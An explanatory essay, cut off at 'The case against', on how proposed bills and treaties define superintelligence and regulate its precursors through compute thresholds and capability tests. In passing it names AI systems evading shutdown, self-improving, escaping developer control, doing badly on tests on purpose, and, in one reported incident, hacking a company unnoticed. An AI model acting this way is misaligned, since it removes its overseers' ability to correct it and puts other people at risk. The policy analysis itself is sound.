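# Superintelligence and its precursors in AI regulation: compute, datacenters and deployed models

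## What counts as superintelligence and what counts as a precursor

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at practically all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several large AI companies have said they intend to. Since 2025, researchers, campaigners and a growing number of legislators have been trying to stop them by law. Bills to prohibit superintelligence reached the British Parliament and the United States Congress in September 2026, and researchers have drafted a treaty that would prohibit it worldwide.

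A ban on superintelligence is hard to enforce because there is currently no superintelligence to inspect. Inspectors can instead visit datacenters, companies that train AI models, and offices whose staff use those models. Each of these might contribute to a superintelligence, and campaigners call such things precursors. But biologists, programmers and armies already depend on them, so a law that restricts precursors also burdens people with no interest in superintelligence. How widely that burden spreads depends on how the law defines superintelligence and what it counts as a precursor.

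### Defining the target

The shortest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit. Its signatories, at least 71,390 of them, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets the threshold at "most cognitive tasks".

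A system might beat every living person at mathematics, programming, translation and law exams and still be poor at running a business for a year. It would be a superintelligence under one wording of the definition but not the other. The difference does little harm in a petition, but in a criminal statute it could determine whether someone goes to prison.

The signatories disagree about whether the Statement is a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the same announcement that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings fit a prohibition that can be lifted under certain conditions. Neither helps identify precursors, because the text contains nothing about chips, datacenters or existing models beyond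 a favorable mention of "innovative AI tools".

ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies lawmakers for a prohibition, uses a different threshold. Its 2026 essay *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, defines ASI as systems "powerful enough to outsmart, outdo and outcompete humans and humanity". A system must therefore be able to outcompete humanity as a whole. A machine that is better than any single person at any single task might still lose to eight billion people who can coordinate and who control the power stations. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, also for ControlAI, refers to "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems", so the threshold could be met by many copies working together, none of which would meet it alone.

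A court cannot easily apply "outcompete humanity", and ControlAI chose a narrower definition when it drafted a statute. Its *UK ASI Security Bill* defines an ASI system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not require the system to be good at most things. On a broad reading, a model that excelled only at breaking into government networks might qualify, even if no one would call it superintelligent in the ordinary sense.

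Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. Without the government's backing, the bill will probably not become law. Private members' bills rarely do, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

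The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers regard ASI as an extinction risk, has written the most severe definition. Its treaty proposal exists in more than one version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a familiar definition of ASI as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more operational. Its Article II defines ASI as any AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

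This definition usefully names the harm the treaty is meant to prevent, but it is impossible to test. A laboratory can't check whether an AI could destroy humanity without risking that outcome, and a negative result from a milder test would prove little. Under MIRI's draft, a developer who trains an AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorization from the treaty's agency is therefore presumed to have been aiming at superintelligence. Nobody has to prove what the finished system could do. In practice, the treaty is enforced through these limits, and the definition serves to explain their purpose.

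A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines the two approaches. It covers any system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. This definition is broader than MIRI's, and it again raises the question of how many fields a system must outperform humans in, which matters because some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

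### Two meanings of "precursor"

Leahy and Alfour give the broadest definition of a precursor: any tool, technology, technique, resource or piece of equipment that is "critical to the development of ASI". Their essay then covers two of these, computing power and the AI systems already in circulation.

The British bill uses a narrower term, "ASI precursor resource", and one condition is that the resource must be measurable by quantity, capacity or throughput. Chips meet this condition because an inspector can count them. It is less clear that a published training technique does, although it may do more to bring superintelligence closer than another warehouse of chips would. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the bill's aim as monitoring and restricting such resources so that they cannot materially contribute to ASI.

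In its earlier campaign, ControlAI used "precursors" to mean abilities that a model may have, rather than hardware such as chips. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes prohibiting "superintelligence precursors such as automated AI research and hacking". The American bill follows this older usage. According to HK01's Chinese-language news report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), the draft would ban ASI and any system with precursor traits: evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, improving the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or recursively improving itself.

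Legislators in London and Washington introduced bills about two weeks apart that use "precursor" to mean different things. In the British bill, a precursor is an input that someone can count before the dangerous system exists. In the American bill, it is a capability that someone has to look for in an existing model. Regulating inputs therefore allows earlier action than regulating capabilities, but it is less well targeted and affects many harmless users.

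The two meanings of "precursor" also make ControlAI's position look less consistent than it may be. The group once wanted to prohibit precursors, and Leahy and Alfour now want to "regulate and monitor" them. Some of that apparent softening is only a change in what the word refers to, from hacking ability to datacenters. It is clearer to reserve "precursor" for tools, techniques, resources and existing systems, and to call an ability such as hacking a dangerous capability.

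A finished model belongs under both headings. Leahy and Alfour describe Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as already superhuman at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. If they are right, Mythos has a dangerous capability. It is also an input, because Anthropic can train it further or use it to help develop its successor.

### How a model is made and used

The inputs are easier to follow with a model small enough to write down. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will stay, and tries the formula

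days = w × age + b.

The numbers w and b are the model's parameters, or weights. To train the model, the hospital's computer starts with arbitrary values, then repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the records of past patients and adjusts w and b to reduce the error. If training ends with w = 0.1 and b = 1, the formula gives 7 days for a new patient aged 60. Running the trained model to get an answer like this is called inference. Here it takes one multiplication and one addition, or two floating-point operations (FLOP), and does not change the weights. The hospital might later adjust w and b further using only records from its children's ward, which is called post-training.

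According to Scher and colleagues, a modern language model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Training, rather than an engineer, sets their values. Nobody can tell from the weights what the model will be able to do, which is a large part of why capabilities are so hard to write into law.

Adjusting so many weights takes specialized chips. One NVIDIA H100, the chip that the If Anyone Builds It treaty uses as its unit, performs at best about 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Scher and colleagues estimate that total at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 that year, would need eight years to do this at full speed, and real installations do not reach full speed. To finish in two months at half speed,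 a developer needs around 1,560 H100s in a datacenter, a building with the power supply, cooling and fast connections that let them work as one machine.

Some of these inputs are easier to obtain than others. Chips are physical, expensive and slow to move, but weights are a file, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model once training ends. If the developer publishes the file for download (releasing "open weights"), no later law can retrieve the copies. Techniques are even harder to contain because people remember them. The treaty's definition of the methods behind frontier models covers network architectures, data curation and training algorithms, among others. It excludes prompting, which changes a model's input but not its weights.

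The same chips can train AI models and run deployed ones. A rack used to train a new model in March can be running a model that answers questions from hospital staff in April.

### Dual use, and what a rule can do about it

A resource is dual-use if it serves both the purpose that a rule is meant to prevent and purposes that the rule is meant to leave alone. In arms control, the term usually separates military from civilian uses, but Leahy and Alfour count battlefield uses among those worth protecting, and mention the Russo-Ukrainian war and the recent conflict between the United States and Iran. They also cite AlphaFold, the system behind large advances in biology, and the AI agents that mathematicians and programmers use. They say that AI handles the majority of software development tasks but give no figures, though their argument does not depend on the share being a majority.

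They think superintelligence is not dual-use, because nobody could control it and so nobody could put it to good use. They would therefore have a country ban superintelligence unilaterally, but they oppose a ban on new datacenters by the United States alone. Someone who thinks superintelligence could be controlled will see less difference between it and datacenters. The Future of Life Institute's signatories allow for that view, since their prohibition would end once the science is good enough.

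A legislature can ban a dual-use precursor, license it, monitor it or leave it unregulated. Under licensing, nobody may go ahead until an authority has approved. Under monitoring, developers don't need permission, but an authority can see what they are doing and has to notice trouble in time.

The MIRI agreement would apply different rules mostly according to scale. The largest training runs would be illegal, a middle band would need both approval and monitoring, and small runs would need neither. Anyone who owns more than a small cluster of chips would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors can enter. The agreement would also explicitly exempt specific applications such as self-driving cars. The same chips could therefore be subject to several rules at once. For example, inspectors could monitor a hospital's cluster while the hospital freely runs existing models on it, but a very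 large training run on the same machines would be illegal.

The American bill would ban ASI permanently. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems below ASI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval, a form of licence, before deploying such a system. The Trump administration has already ruled out mandatory licensing before the release of new models in Executive Order 14409, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

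Other proposals are vaguer about which treatment they intend. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group's summary of its British text, uses the phrase "monitor and restrict", and a restriction could be anything from a reporting requirement to a ceiling. Leahy and Alfour's "regulate and monitor" is just as open, but the penalties they suggest include export controls on countries that build datacenters "above a certain level", which would amount to prohibiting datacenters above that size.

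## Why a ban on a capability reaches back to its inputs

The British and American bills and MIRI's treaty all go further than banning superintelligence itself. A legislature could pass only that ban, without restricting chips, datacenters or existing models. Developers could then train whatever they liked, and prosecutors would act only if one of them produced a superintelligence. Most criminal law works roughly this way, relying on the threat of punishment to keep harms rare.

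MIRI's researchers give the fullest argument for extending a ban on superintelligence to its inputs. They argue that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and that nobody knows how far development can go before the danger becomes irreversible. Courts and armies may also be unable to stop a superintelligence once it exists. They conclude that a ban has to apply earlier, to something an inspector can measure.

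### Testing the argument

The first premise is hard to dispute. Scher and colleagues write that the field has no reliable methods for predicting when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, and they conclude that governments should set conservative limits. But this uncertainty also makes the limits harder to choose, because the officials who set them can't predict what a training run of a given size will produce any better than developers can. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous capabilities.

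A compute limit can still be justified despite this, because it needs only the weaker claim that a model no larger than those already in use, and trained by the same methods, probably won't cause a catastrophe. Experience with existing models supports that claim, but it provides much less evidence about a model of the same size trained by a better method.

Article I of the If Anyone Builds It treaty text obliges each party to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI). It also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", citing "the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI".

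Uncertainty alone doesn't determine how early to stop. Let b be the benefit of having the next generation of models now rather than later, p the probability that this generation crosses the point of no return, and L the loss if it does. Going ahead makes sense only if

b > p × L.

Suppose a government values the next generation of models at $1 trillion and puts the chance that it causes a catastrophe at one in a thousand. The government should stop if it values the loss from that catastrophe at more than $1,000 trillion, or roughly nine years of the world's economic output. Human extinction would exceed that on almost any accounting. But a government that puts the chance at one in a billion would probably go ahead, and no experiment can establish which estimate is right. MIRI's researchers, who argue from a chance of extinction of around 10 percent, propose a ceiling slightly below the training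 compute of several existing models. That ceiling reflects a judgment about how much caution is warranted, and someone who thinks catastrophe is less likely could accept the whole argument and still set it much higher.

Scher and colleagues have a second reason to stop early, which I find more persuasive because it depends less on p.

If a trained model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would mean more invasive inspection of ordinary computing. A model that could automate AI research would cause a similar problem, because it might find algorithms that need fewer chips than the rules assume. The agreement therefore aims to halt development before AI can automate AI research, a point that may come well before superintelligence.

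The third premise, that a finished superintelligence may be beyond enforcement, depends on how superintelligence is defined. The bill would have a new federal agency supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The agency could also order developers to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet or disable them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. But the summary defines superintelligence partly as AI able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", and officials can hardly count on destroying such a system by order. The premise is weaker under the bill's other definition, which concerns cognitive performance, because an AI might outperform people in most fields and still run in one building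 whose electricity people control.

Ordinary criminal law can also deter people before they finish a crime, and courts can punish attempts. This would work on some developers, but it would do little to deter one who believes the system will be safe or who expects success to put the company out of a court's reach. Convicting someone of an attempt also requires proof of intent, and companies that now announce their aim would presumably stop announcing it once such a statement became evidence of a crime.

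Even if all three premises hold, they don't single out compute. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would base developers' audit duties on their revenue and resources. Revenue is easy to audit, but a secret state project may have none. Compute is a closer proxy for capability, since large training runs need thousands of expensive chips.

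The argument also applies to inputs that are much harder to measure than compute. Capabilities improve through both more computing power and better algorithms, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research too. They call this controversial and "normally a bad idea", but think that limiting only compute or only research would let progress continue through the other. Anyone who accepts the case for compute limits but rejects research limits has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to both.

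### How laws connect capabilities to inputs

Article I limits its ban on activities that "materially advance toward ASI" with the words "as described in this Treaty", so the later articles determine which activities count. Without that limit, the ban might cover a chip factory or a university course in machine learning. The phrase "materially advance toward ASI" mainly explains the purpose of the later articles, so that a court or treaty body can see why an agreement about superintelligence includes a limit on chips.

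MIRI's clause presumes that unauthorized training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so an enforcer does not have to prove intent. Chip records and electricity bills can help show that a training run exceeded the limits, and the agency's own files can show that nobody authorized it. A developer with innocent aims can avoid the presumption by asking permission first. But a company that exceeds the limits because it miscounted its compute starts in the same legal position as a secret superintelligence project.

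The European Union's AI Act also uses a presumption, but about what a model can do rather than what its developer was trying to do, as in MIRI's clause. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute has "high-impact capabilities", and the model's provider can contest this. A mistaken presumption does less harm in Europe, where it leads to extra safety duties rather than a ban. The right to contest suits this milder regime better than it would suit a ban on superintelligence, because the best evidence that a model is harmless comes from examining the finished model, and the ban is meant to apply before one exists.

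Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill defines superintelligence and sets a compute threshold, but does not link the two.

Under the definition, a superintelligence must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them: it can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, it can match or exceed human performance across most domains, and it can potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". The definition matters only for an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, and no duty or penalty depends on meeting it. The program would help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalization.

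The legal duties depend on compute. Any developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in the program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that failed to comply could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. These duties would therefore apply to a mediocre chatbot trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but not to a superintelligence trained with 9 × 10²⁵.

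This separation has some advantages. Words such as "potentially" and "plausibly" would give a defendant plenty to argue about, but in this bill they only direct an investigation. The program would also have to propose hardware monitoring based on the relationships it observes between computing resources and what systems can do, so it would gather evidence on how good a proxy compute is for capability. The Energy Secretary could propose replacing the threshold, but Congress would have to approve the change by joint resolution.

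The bill's larger weakness is timing. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a largely favorable review by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, objects that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally. The bill's text supports most of this criticism. It defines "deploy" as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so the deployment ban would never apply to a superintelligence that a company kept to itself.

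It is less clear whether the disclosure duty could apply earlier. The bill counts someone who takes "steps to initiate a training run" as a developer, which suggests that the Secretary could demand information at that stage. But it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" above the threshold, which suggests that the training must already have happened.

The U.S. Senate bill was still a proposal in February 2026. A much broader draft from Sen. Blackburn's office includes a title whose section headings match the bill's main provisions.

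The Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 relies more heavily on compute. It defines its permanent ban by capability, but its temporary pause generally applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the new department's secretary would adjust each year, as The Standard reported. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and developers could not deploy unreleased ones. The bill also restricts systems that show certain dangerous capabilities. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar emphasized one of these at the launch, recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The compute threshold is the only one of the bill's three triggers that officials could apply without first deciding what a system can do.

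### The objection to bans defined by outcome

A lawyer who has advised technology companies would want a ban on AI that could cause human extinction to specify thresholds and capabilities, so that both the company and the regulator know when it has been broken. Some advocates want the law to name only the outcome and leave the details for later. Once such a law is in force, a company's legal department will look for a reading that allows its next model, and will easily find one because nobody can show in advance that the model would cause extinction.

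Small changes in the wording of the Sanders–Casar bill could greatly affect which AI it covers. The summary released with its announcement on 3 September covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that some existing models already qualified. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, the definition covered AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A developer could plausibly have violated the first version while complying with the second.

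One reply is that a campaign can be less specific than the statute it seeks. Supporters of the 1994 US assault weapons ban campaigned under a short, vague name, but the statute listed particular models and features, and prohibited new magazines holding more than ten rounds. A campaign to ban superintelligence could likewise leave the details to the drafters. This seems right about slogans, but campaigners still need an answer when a legislator asks what the law should prohibit.

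The assault weapons ban also shows how a precise list can fail to serve its purpose. Some of the listed features related more to a rifle's military appearance than to how deadly it was, and powerful hunting rifles remained legal. A compute threshold could fail in the same way if it stopped large harmless models and allowed small dangerous ones.

Others reply that no list will be enough, because nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence. They propose that the United States and China publish a list of forbidden activities and also forbid any unlisted route to superintelligence. This closes the loophole only if both governments are determined to enforce it. The lawyer worries that they won't be, since companies can pressure governments and will exploit any ambiguity in the text. An open-ended prohibition is probably most useful as a supplement to specific limits on known routes, because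 it gives governments a legal basis for acting on new ones.

### Rules triggered by tests

A rule could instead depend on what a model does when tested. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment calls the general form an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, which the primer calls a "tripwire capability", its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until it does. The primer's main example is the ability to guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. The developer could then deploy the model only where determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain them.

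This approach is attractive because people can agree to it without agreeing on whether or when the dangerous capability will arrive. Those who expect it next year also expect the safeguards to take effect then, while those who think it will never arrive expect the commitment to require little beyond testing. The approach also leaves harmless models unrestricted, however large they are.

The difficulty is testing for the capability. In the ideal test for the weapons example, novices would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Since nobody can run that experiment, the primer describes several substitutes. Novices could attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. A human expert could stand in for the model, to show which steps people most need help with. The cheapest and most common method at the time was to ask the model questions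 about biology or chemistry.

Each substitute is easier to run than the ideal test but less informative. A model that fails basic biology questions probably can't guide anyone through making a weapon, but one that answers them well may not be able to either. These easier tests are therefore better at clearing weak models than at identifying dangerous ones, and they become less useful as models improve.

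Test results can also understate or overstate a model's capability. A model may fail because the testers used poor prompts or gave it too few tools, then succeed with a more skilled user. Or it may pass because it memorized similar problems during training. The primer suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards become mandatory when tests show a model getting close to the tripwire. This moves a capability rule some way back toward the inputs, because the developer may have to stop training while the model still lacks the capability.

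A capability rule also relies on developers to notice what their models are doing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face. WLRN reported that members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the incident as an example of how AI systems can launch cyberattacks without humans noticing or intervening. If they are right, occasional tests are not enough and someone also has to watch the models between tests, though one incident is weak evidence about how reliable evaluations are in general.

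Voluntary commitments are also weak because the company can rewrite them. When the primer appeared, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A statute would prevent a company from dropping such a pledge, but the regulator would still depend on the same tests.

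### Three models under three rules

A hypothetical example makes the errors easier to compare. Imagine three models, and suppose that we somehow know how each will turn out.

The first model is a chatbot that answers insurance questions in forty languages. Its developer used 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, and it will never contribute to anything dangerous. The second, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot hold a conversation or write software. It will not contribute to superintelligence either. The third took only 5 × 10²³ operations to train, but an unusually good training method has made it better at AI research than the people who built it. If nobody intervenes, it will help them build a superintelligence within a year.

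The outcome rule bans only finished superintelligence. The tested-capability rule restricts any model that can automate AI research, hack into secure systems or help design biological weapons. The compute rule bans training above 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the Sanders–Casar bill.

| Model | Outcome rule | Tested-capability rule | Compute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chatbot | Allowed, correctly | Allowed, correctly | Banned, wrongly |
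| Large protein model | Allowed, correctly | Depends on the weapons test | Banned, wrongly |
| Small, capable model | Allowed until too late | Restricted, if someone tests it well | Allowed, wrongly |

The outcome rule never burdens a harmless developer, but when it fails, the catastrophe it was written to prevent has happened. The tested-capability rule does best if the tests work. It might restrict the protein model because it could help design weapons, which would be an error in a law about superintelligence but perhaps a sensible precaution on other grounds. It would also miss the third model if the law required tests only for large models, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in effect does.

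The compute rule misclassifies all three models, partly because the example leaves out the case the rule was designed for. That case is a fourth model, which needs 10²⁶ operations to train and will be able to escape its developer's control. The compute rule prevents anyone from training it. Under the tested-capability rule, tests can reveal the danger only once the model, or a partly trained version of it, is running in the developer's datacenter. The outcome rule applies only after the model has escaped, when it may be too late to enforce the rule.

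The choice between the rules therefore depends largely on whether the first dangerous system will look more like the third model or the fourth. The most capable models so far have needed very large training runs, which suggests the fourth. But the third is also plausible, because a single invention can greatly reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2.

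MIRI's agreement is meant to cover both. It would ban the fourth model outright. The third falls within its middle band, where developers need approval and inspectors check that they use only approved training methods. The new method would itself be evidence of a violation. The drawback is that inspectors would have to examine every training run in that band, including runs by researchers whose new methods have nothing to do with superintelligence.

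## Training compute as a legal dividing line

MIRI's middle band, like any compute rule, works only if developers and inspectors can agree on how many operations a training run takes. For a language model, they can closely estimate this from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training text.

### Estimating training compute

During training, a language model reads a token and predicts the next one. Each parameter adds roughly one multiplication and one addition to the prediction, or 2 FLOP. The computer then works backward through the model to find how each parameter affected the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 FLOP. The usual estimate is therefore

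training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek later turned into R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Only these "active" parameters count. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues estimate the model's training compute at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. An official who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the model had passed the threshold.

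An inspector who doesn't trust a developer's figures can use the hardware to calculate the most compute a training run could have used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, an older chip than the H100, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. The inspector can multiply this figure by the number of chips and weeks. Cloud companies can supply both numbers without seeing a developer's code or data.

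The legal texts differ in which operations they count. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits makes it faster but less precise. A 2023 treaty draft by Andrea Miotti, discussed below, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that definition would exclude most of the operations in a modern training run, which use fewer bits. MIRI's agreement avoids this by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

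Whether to count post-training compute is a harder question. Heim and Koessler would count only the first large training run. They point out that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute, and that outside companies often fine-tune the same model many times. But they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Unlike Heim and Koessler's proposal, a recital in the EU's law counts fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data.

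The 1 percent figure is also out of date. Developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that adjusts a model's weights according to how well it performs tasks. A rule that ignored reinforcement learning would give developers a reason to shift compute to it.

### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, the total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The developer of such a model must publish a report on it by the time of release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish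 a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act uses the same figure. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, reports that the act will apply from January 2027 to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the original act allowed $10 million.

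None of these laws prohibits training a model of any size, but the draft treaties would. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that countries regulate AI systems above 10²¹ FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. A single H100 at full speed would pass the lower threshold in under twelve days, so the regulated group would include some hobbyists. Above the upper threshold, the treaty would prohibit the "possession and use" of systems as well as their development. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Miotti's treaty would have outlawed all of them, including those that anyone can download. MIRI's agreement would prohibit new training above the same threshold but allow existing models to stay in use, with a separate limit on their post-training.

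Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits on both training and running models in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The total computation behind any output of a model could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and a model could not run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report once they reached a hundredth of either limit. A cluster working at the maximum rate would reach the maximum total in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months.

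| Text | Threshold | Consequence | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Oversight |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on the model, report safety incidents; more duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Oversight |
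| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety protocols, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Oversight |
| Miotti's draft | 10²¹ FLOP | Show compliance with national safeguards | Oversight |
| Miotti's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | No development, possession or use | Ban |
| MIRI's agreement | 10²² FLOP | Obtain approval and accept monitoring | Licence |
| MIRI's agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | No training | Ban |
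| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Report compute use | Oversight |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP/s | No training or running beyond the cap | Ban |

The two treaty drafts ban training at a level of compute that the laws in force do not require companies to report. For example, training a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024 would have cost about $3.5 million in rented chips, at the optimistic prices Heim and Koessler use. A company that did this would fall below the EU, California and New York thresholds, but under MIRI's agreement it would be presumed to be building superintelligence.

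Heim and Koessler recommend the reverse. They think that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds, because compute is a crude measure that will catch harmless models, and this mistake does more harm when the penalty is a ban. Scher and colleagues would reply that missing a dangerous model does far more harm. They also chose a low threshold partly as a buffer, since they expect 10²⁴ FLOP to produce more capable models by the time an agreement takes effect.

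Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, although he too wants to prevent superintelligence. He intends it only as a backstop against runaway development, and no known model had reached it when he proposed it. He concedes that it probably wouldn't stop AI that was powerful enough to disrupt society but not superintelligent. He relies on licensing and strict liability to address that risk. Under strict liability, developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would pay for any harm, even if nobody proved negligence.

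### The case for counting compute

A regulator could choose which models to focus on by their capabilities, number of users or potential harm. Heim and Koessler accept that capability and risk estimates would track danger better than compute does, but they argue for compute mostly on grounds of timing and cost. Large training runs are so expensive that developers plan them carefully and can tell a regulator beforehand roughly how much compute a run will use. Nobody can estimate capabilities or the number of users that way before training.

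Compute is also harder to manipulate than test results. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test, or choose a test it will do well on. With a given training method, however, less compute generally produces a weaker model, so a developer who cuts compute to avoid the rule also makes the model less dangerous. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small companies. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, excluding salaries and experiments.

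Training compute is linked to risk in three steps. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, the measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to come with greater capabilities, which tend to bring greater risk. Researchers have measured the first relationship closely enough to call it a scaling law, but the other two are looser. Capabilities can appear to jump while the loss falls smoothly, and risk also depends on who has the model and how well society can defend itself. Even if each step had a strong correlation of 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk could be only about 0.5 (0.8³).

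Training compute is a good enough measure for deciding which developers to question. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as an "initial filter", after which evaluations determine what safeguards a model needs. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in detail. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create, without presuming that every large platform is harmful.

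*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the same distinction between oversight and restriction. A registration rule applied to the wrong company causes some unnecessary paperwork, but a rule that prevents deployment needs a careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks, and a way to revise the criteria. The paper adds that until governments have agencies able to evaluate AI systems well, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies.

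A ban on training can't use compute to select models for evaluation, since there is no finished model to evaluate. Heim and Koessler allow for precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Similarly, the technical body in MIRI's agreement could authorize training above 10²⁴ FLOP, under supervision, for uses such as medical technology. The developer would have to make its case from the design and the data, before there were any results.

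### The case against

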